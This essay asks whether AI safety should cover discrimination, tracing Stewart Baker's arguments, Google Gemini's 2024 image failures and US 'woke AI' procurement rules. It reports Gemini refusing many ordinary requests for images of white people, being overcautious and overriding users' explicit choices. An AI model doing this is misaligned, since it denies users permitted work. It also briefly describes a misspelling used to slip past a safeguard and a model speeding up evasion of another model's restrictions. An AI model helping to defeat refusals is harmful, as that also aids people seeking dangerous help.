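The case for including discrimination in AI safety starts from the ordinary meaning of "safe", by which a product is unsafe if it hurts the people who use it or are subject to it. An average can hide that it hurts some of them far more than others. Suppose a chatbot gives sound advice about a suspected poisoning in English but poor advice in Spanish. A company that tested it only in English would call it safe, even though its advice could endanger Spanish-speaking families.

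*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) calls this "unfair capability distribution", meaning that a system performs worse for some groups in a way that harms them. Its example is lower-quality output for prompts in languages other than English. The paper lists this alongside toxic content, privacy, misinformation and other harms. A separate category, unfair representation, covers showing a group too often as well as too rarely, so it would also apply to an image generator that added minorities where they did not belong. These definitions do not require proportional results in hiring or lending. Better Spanish data could fix the poisoning advice, much as better data had helped to fix face recognition.

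The definitions do, however, put a stereotyped picture of a nurse under the same heading as far more serious dangers. A company can then report progress on safety after fixing the pictures, and people who dislike the work on stereotypes may come to distrust everything else called safety. Baker, for example, already thought AI might be moving dangerously fast, yet he used the reputation of trust and safety teams as a reason to dismiss the pause letter, which was about that danger.

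The two kinds of safety are easier to distinguish in an argument than to separate in a model. In December 2023 Baker reported that one model could help a user find ways around another's restrictions 25 times faster, which he called good news for people who hate AI's "ham-handed political correctness." But OpenAI also used fine-tuning to make GPT-4 refuse requests for help with crimes. A method that defeats refusals in general will help someone who wants bomb instructions as well as someone who wants a rude joke. Anyone who shares Baker's view of catastrophe therefore has a reason to want those restrictions to be narrower but also harder to break.

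Researchers disagree in a similar way to Baker and MacCarthy. Those who stress present harms think that speculation about superhuman machines draws attention and political effort away from what companies are doing now. Those who stress catastrophe reply that nobody can correct an extinction afterwards, so precautions have to be taken beforehand. The signatories of the pause letter accordingly wanted powerful systems built only once people were confident that the risks would be manageable. The strength of each position depends largely on how likely such a disaster is and whether work on one problem takes effort away from the other. In law it often need not, because the outside audits and liability that the signatories requested could also be used against a hiring program that discriminates.

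Baker was right that some people oppose talk of existential risk because they fear it is a distraction, and MacCarthy had told him so directly. That motive doesn't show that they are wrong about the risk. People can also doubt the risk for technical reasons, as Baker did when he brought up multiplication. His remark about "the left" was too broad as well. By May 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, one of the best-known left-wing politicians in the United States, was warning that humanity could lose control of AI and had hosted an event on its existential threat. That month the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna discussed the event on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, and Hanna called it "really disappointing" to see him going deeper into "the doomer space".

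### What governments changed in 2025 and 2026

Two governments later made a distinction similar to Baker's. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security, and the department told the centre to prioritise demonstrable risks, including cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons.

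The British decision is more telling because a Labour government had little reason to side with the American right in a dispute over woke AI. It suggests that officials with different politics also saw a practical advantage in separating catastrophic risks from arguments about speech. The new names and remits show what officials wanted from then on, but neither government showed that its institute had been working mostly on bias, as Baker's remark would imply.

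In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that helps organisations find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. R Street, a free-market think tank that welcomed most of the plan, pointed out that "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in the framework. It also noted that the change would not directly regulate how anyone builds a model.

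NIST's framework, which dates from January 2023, did contain DEI language for the administration to remove. But it lists "safe" and "fair" as separate qualities of a trustworthy system, so deleting that language would leave its definition of safety unchanged.

The American centre has since worked on the kind of danger that Baker took seriously. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), which uses the centre's newer abbreviation, describes DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Scale AI published it in October.

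A narrower remit has not given the centre stable leadership or made its work easier to check. In July, Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that Fall had resigned after three months and that the head of NIST would fill in. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not released the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By November, the centre still had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Outsiders therefore have little way to judge how well the centre guards against catastrophes, which are now its main focus.

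## February 2024: Google Gemini's images and Baker's reading of them

Baker was already complaining about image generators in April 2023, ten months before Google's became notorious. His complaint then was that Microsoft's Bing Image Creator would not draw Taiwan's flag, which had nothing to do with diversity. Bing also would not draw China's flag, although it accepted requests for the American and German ones, so Microsoft was presumably trying to stay out of a quarrel between governments.

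On 14 November 2023, Baker and his guest Adam Hickey disagreed on The Cyberlaw Podcast about how seriously to take press claims that AI generates biased images. Baker's episode notes don't include Hickey's reasons. Baker complained of "the reverse", an AI that kept pretending there were a lot of black and female judges on the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

He returned to those judges in *Images that Bing Image Creator won't create*, an essay published by The Volokh Conspiracy. He suspected that Microsoft had adjusted the program to avoid "gotcha" claims of bias. But he got male judges just by asking for them, so the adjustment changed Bing's default, which users could override.

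Baker was more bothered when Bing refused a request for a cartoon about censorship by social media companies. He had asked for a man with a loudspeaker addressing people who wore gags or tape over their mouths. Bing drew the image one day and rejected the request the next as a breach of its safety standards. Baker thought that companies write broad rules to satisfy left-leaning critics, then add code that blocks even more than the rules require, so that nothing forbidden slips through. He admitted that he had only a "pinhole view" of the system, but his explanation is plausible, and Google soon described something similar in its own product.

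### What Gemini produced

In early February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot, formerly Bard, the ability to make pictures of people. Gemini passed users' requests to a separate image model, Imagen 2.

By 21 February, a post showing Gemini's versions of the Founding Fathers, Vikings and the Pope was spreading on X. Reason (2024) reproduced it the next day and judged that Gemini could not depict historical scenes without making the characters nonwhite. Another user asked for "a 1943 German Solidier". *Generative Baseline Hell and the Regulation of Machine-Learning Foundation Models* (Grimmelmann, Reid and Rozenshtein, 2024) reports that the results included an Asian woman and a Black man in Nazi uniforms. The user had misspelled "soldier" on purpose to get a response, which suggests that a safeguard would have blocked the correct spelling. The misspelling got past that safeguard, but Gemini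 still varied the soldiers' race and gender.

Gemini also refused many requests for images of white people. According to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*, the newsletter Stratechery found that it seemed to refuse every attempt to generate white men. Google's communications team replied on 21 February that showing a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". On 22 February, the company stopped Gemini from generating any images of people.

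Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). "This wasn't what we intended," he wrote. He said Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Over time, the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive.

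Late on 27 February the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias", which he called completely unacceptable. The memo covered text as well as images. Gemini had told one user that it was hard to say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, though Google appears to have since fixed that answer. Pichai pledged to relaunch the feature within weeks. He also promised better launch procedures and more thorough testing, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024), which carried NPR's report.

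Six months later, in August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that images of people would return with a newer model, Imagen 3, starting with Advanced, Business and Enterprise users in English. Google assured users that "you remain in control of the creative process". NBC Los Angeles reported that Gemini still would not make realistic pictures of identifiable people, any pictures of minors, or very violent or sexual scenes.

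### How prompt rewriting went wrong

Prompt rewriting changes or adds to a user's request before the image generator receives it, without changing the image model itself. For example, if someone types "a doctor", the generator might receive "a South Asian woman who is a doctor". OpenAI did this before Google. Platformer's author had noticed ChatGPT adding gender and race to his requests when OpenAI built its DALL-E 3 image generator into the chatbot.

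Developers adopted the method because earlier generators reproduced stereotypes. Racket News' *I Wrote What?* recounts a Washington Post test in which requests for "attractive people" produced young, light-skinned faces, requests for a "productive person" almost always produced a white person, and requests for people "at social services" produced black people. Such images can be less varied than reality. A model trained mostly on pictures of male doctors will tend to draw a man when asked for a doctor, even though many doctors are women.

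Developers also have a commercial reason to vary the people in their images. A company with users all over the world usually doesn't know who is asking for a picture or whom they hope to see. Four pictures of similar people may disappoint most users, so varying the people makes it more likely that one picture will do. Rewriting prompts also costs less than improving the training data. Adobe paid photographers to take thousands of pictures for its Firefly generator, which is closer to how developers improved face recognition.

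A made-up example, which is not Google's code, shows how the method fails. Suppose a rewriter picks one of four ethnic descriptions at random for each of four pictures, and a user asks for a historical group whose members all fitted only one of them. Each picture has a 1 in 4 chance of being right, so the chance that all four are right is (¼)⁴, or 1 in 256. On average, three of the four will be wrong.

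Rewriting less often would not solve the problem. If the software left half the requests alone, and the generator always got those right, each picture would be right with probability ½ + ½ × ¼, or ⅝, and all four would be right only about 15% of the time. The rewriter needs a rule for when not to add variety, and applying that rule takes some knowledge of history. It has to recognise that "Founding Fathers", unlike "fathers", refers to particular people, and it has to handle a misspelled request for a German soldier.

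Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and that Google's staff probably hadn't had the resources to do it properly in the time available. That fits the first fault Raghavan described. Raghavan mentioned only "tuning", not rewriting, so it's unclear from Google's post how much of the trouble came from edited requests and how much from the models' training.

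### Whether Google meant it

Baker published *Google's Gemini Tells Us Exactly What's Wrong with Silicon Valley* (Baker, 2024), his notes to episode 493, on the afternoon of 27 February, four days after Raghavan's explanation and shortly before Pichai's memo. He wrote that the images "were not errors" but "entirely deliberate efforts" to give users what Google "in its wisdom thinks they should want". He accused the company of "sneakily editing" requests to specify, for example, "indigenous" founding fathers, and thought the bizarre results showed a unique mixture of hubris and incompetence.

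Baker's reading combines three claims: that Google deliberately tuned Gemini for diversity, that it intended the historical results, and that its motive was to steer users.

Google admitted that it had tuned Gemini's image generation. Raghavan wrote that the company wanted Gemini to work well for people everywhere, and that someone who asks for football players probably does not want players of only one ethnicity. Baker was right to resist calling the whole affair a random malfunction.

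The evidence that Google intended the historical images is weak. The company disowned them and shut the feature down within about a day of the viral post. It also had no obvious reason to want images of black Nazis, which flattered no one and gave the satirical site Babylon Bee the joke Baker used to open his episode. Baker's charge of incompetence also suggests the images were unintended, since producing indigenous Founding Fathers would not have been incompetent if Google had wanted them. But he may have meant only that Google chose the policy deliberately and carried it out badly, in which case he and Raghavan disagreed mainly about the motive.

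Raghavan was defending his employer, and his account leaves two things unexplained. One is how the feature passed its tests. "Founding Fathers" is an obvious request for an American tester to try, so either nobody tried it or nobody who saw the result stopped the launch. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the images a self-portrait of Google's "bureaucratic corporate culture", in a remark quoted by National Review. If staff hesitated to object to too much diversity, that could explain the lapse without anyone having planned it, but Graham offered only an impression, without evidence from inside the company.

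Raghavan also did not explain why Gemini so often refused requests for white people. General overcaution should have affected requests for other groups too. Perhaps Google had trained the model to treat requests for only white people as a sign of racism, and it then refused innocent requests as well. Baker's essay on Bing describes this kind of failure, in which code blocks far more than the rule behind it requires. That explanation fits the refusals better than his later claim that everything was deliberate.

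When a user doesn't specify a person's race, any image generator has to use some default. Grimmelmann and his co-authors argue that these models have no neutral baseline. If the prompt isn't rewritten, the default comes from whatever pictures the developer happened to collect, and a stereotyped default also gives users something they did not ask for. Google may have added variety to a prompt like "someone walking a dog" because it guessed that people would like the result, or because it feared headlines about racist AI, so the added variety doesn't show that it wanted to improve anyone's opinions.

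Baker's charge is stronger where users had stated what they wanted. Bing had given him male judges as soon as he asked for them, but Gemini often would not show white people even when users asked for them. Raghavan himself wrote that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that image. Gemini overrode those users' choices, whatever the company intended. If it also edited their requests without telling them, they could not easily see why the picture was wrong. Such hidden editing would resemble the hidden retraining of hiring and admissions software that Baker had warned about in *Stealth Quotas*.

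Baker called the results "diversity quotas", but they are only loosely comparable to quotas in hiring or admissions, where an applicant can lose a place. When a program draws a Viking with a historically inaccurate skin color, the harm is that the picture is false or that the user cannot get the one they want.

Baker credited his guests Mark MacCarthy and Jim Dempsey with asking the broader question of whether developers' assurances about their guardrails can be trusted. The question does not depend on Google's motive. The company had put a fairly simple safeguard into a flagship product, and it produced results that Google's executives said they had never wanted. Users could see that mistake in the pictures, but if a safeguard against helping someone build a weapon failed, the public might not find out for a long time.

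### The 2025 order on "woke AI"

Seventeen months later, on 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which restricts which language models federal agencies may buy. It criticizes "one major AI model" for changing the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when asked for pictures of them. The order does not name Google, but these are the three subjects of the viral post from February 2024.

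The order also adopts an explanation much like Baker's, that the developer trained the model to put DEI ahead of accuracy. Google said it had forgotten an exception, and if prompt rewriting was the main cause, "trained" is the wrong word. The order counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation" in a model's output as DEI. Under that definition, even a prompt rewriter that varied only the race or sex of unnamed doctors and dog walkers might count as DEI.

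Agencies are to buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the second principle partly through disclosure, for example by showing the agency the standing instructions the model receives with every request.

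If Gemini answered a factual request with an image of a black Founding Father, it would fail the accuracy test whether or not anyone intended that result. Google's intentions would matter under the neutrality principle, as would disclosure. A developer might comply if it published its instruction to rewrite prompts, but not if it hid it.

But the order defines a language model as one that generates "natural-language responses", which does not describe an image generator. Vought (2025) told agencies in the implementing guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, to apply it to image tools "where practicable". The mandatory rules therefore only partly cover the kind of product in the order's best-known example.

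Law professor Alan Rozenshtein judged the order likely constitutional and its principles reasonable, though imperfectly worded. Eugene Volokh quoted that assessment in *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy in August 2025. Rozenshtein was also one of the three scholars who had argued that neutral baselines do not exist. The two positions are compatible if "neutral" means avoiding deliberate partisanship, but they leave an agency with no obvious way to measure whether a model is neutral.

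Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued his guidance on 11 December 2025. It dropped the order's phrase "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle and mainly required documents from vendors. At a minimum, a vendor must supply its rules on acceptable use, a summary of how the model works and performs, help for users, and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can also ask about the model's standing instructions, its content filters and the vendor's own tests for bias. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

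Two weeks after the March deadline, Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, praised the aim but objected that vendors could evaluate themselves and that agencies had to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most leading developers already had contracts. Her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had joined others in warning the budget office that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, was not neutral, citing its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its Holocaust-denial talking points. The administration kept expanding Grok's use. Hickok was a party to that complaint, but her example is a fair test of whether officials will enforce neutrality against a slant that isn't progressive.

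In May 2026 the Energy Department began requiring a contract clause on the principles in many of its AI purchases, though not yet in its management and operating contracts. Its letter *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) also tells officials to require a plan for testing and mitigating bias, which it defines as "systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes". An order against DEI led one department to demand the kind of testing that civil rights groups had wanted Congress to require, although the letter does not require equal results between groups.

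The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, had more trouble writing its clause. Its June draft removed a reference to DEI but kept the two principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). In August, four advocacy groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asked the agency to delete the principles. EPIC (2026), the privacy group that published their objections, called the provision technically infeasible and poorly defined. It warned that an administration could use its own undefined benchmarks to press developers to change the political slant of their models. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that technology companies also objected to the draft.

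The agency gave up most of the disputed wording. The final clause, effective 19 October, drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments and requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to design models that answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may still test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government therefore keeps much of the discretion that EPIC had warned about.

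The Pentagon kept the original language. On 20 October its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent purchasing officials templates for writing the two principles into contracts. Officials can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that Tenaglia called compliance with the White House directives mandatory. A company that sells the same model through both agencies may therefore have to promise the Pentagon that the model is ideologically neutral, but promise GSA only reasonable efforts to make it accurate and objective.
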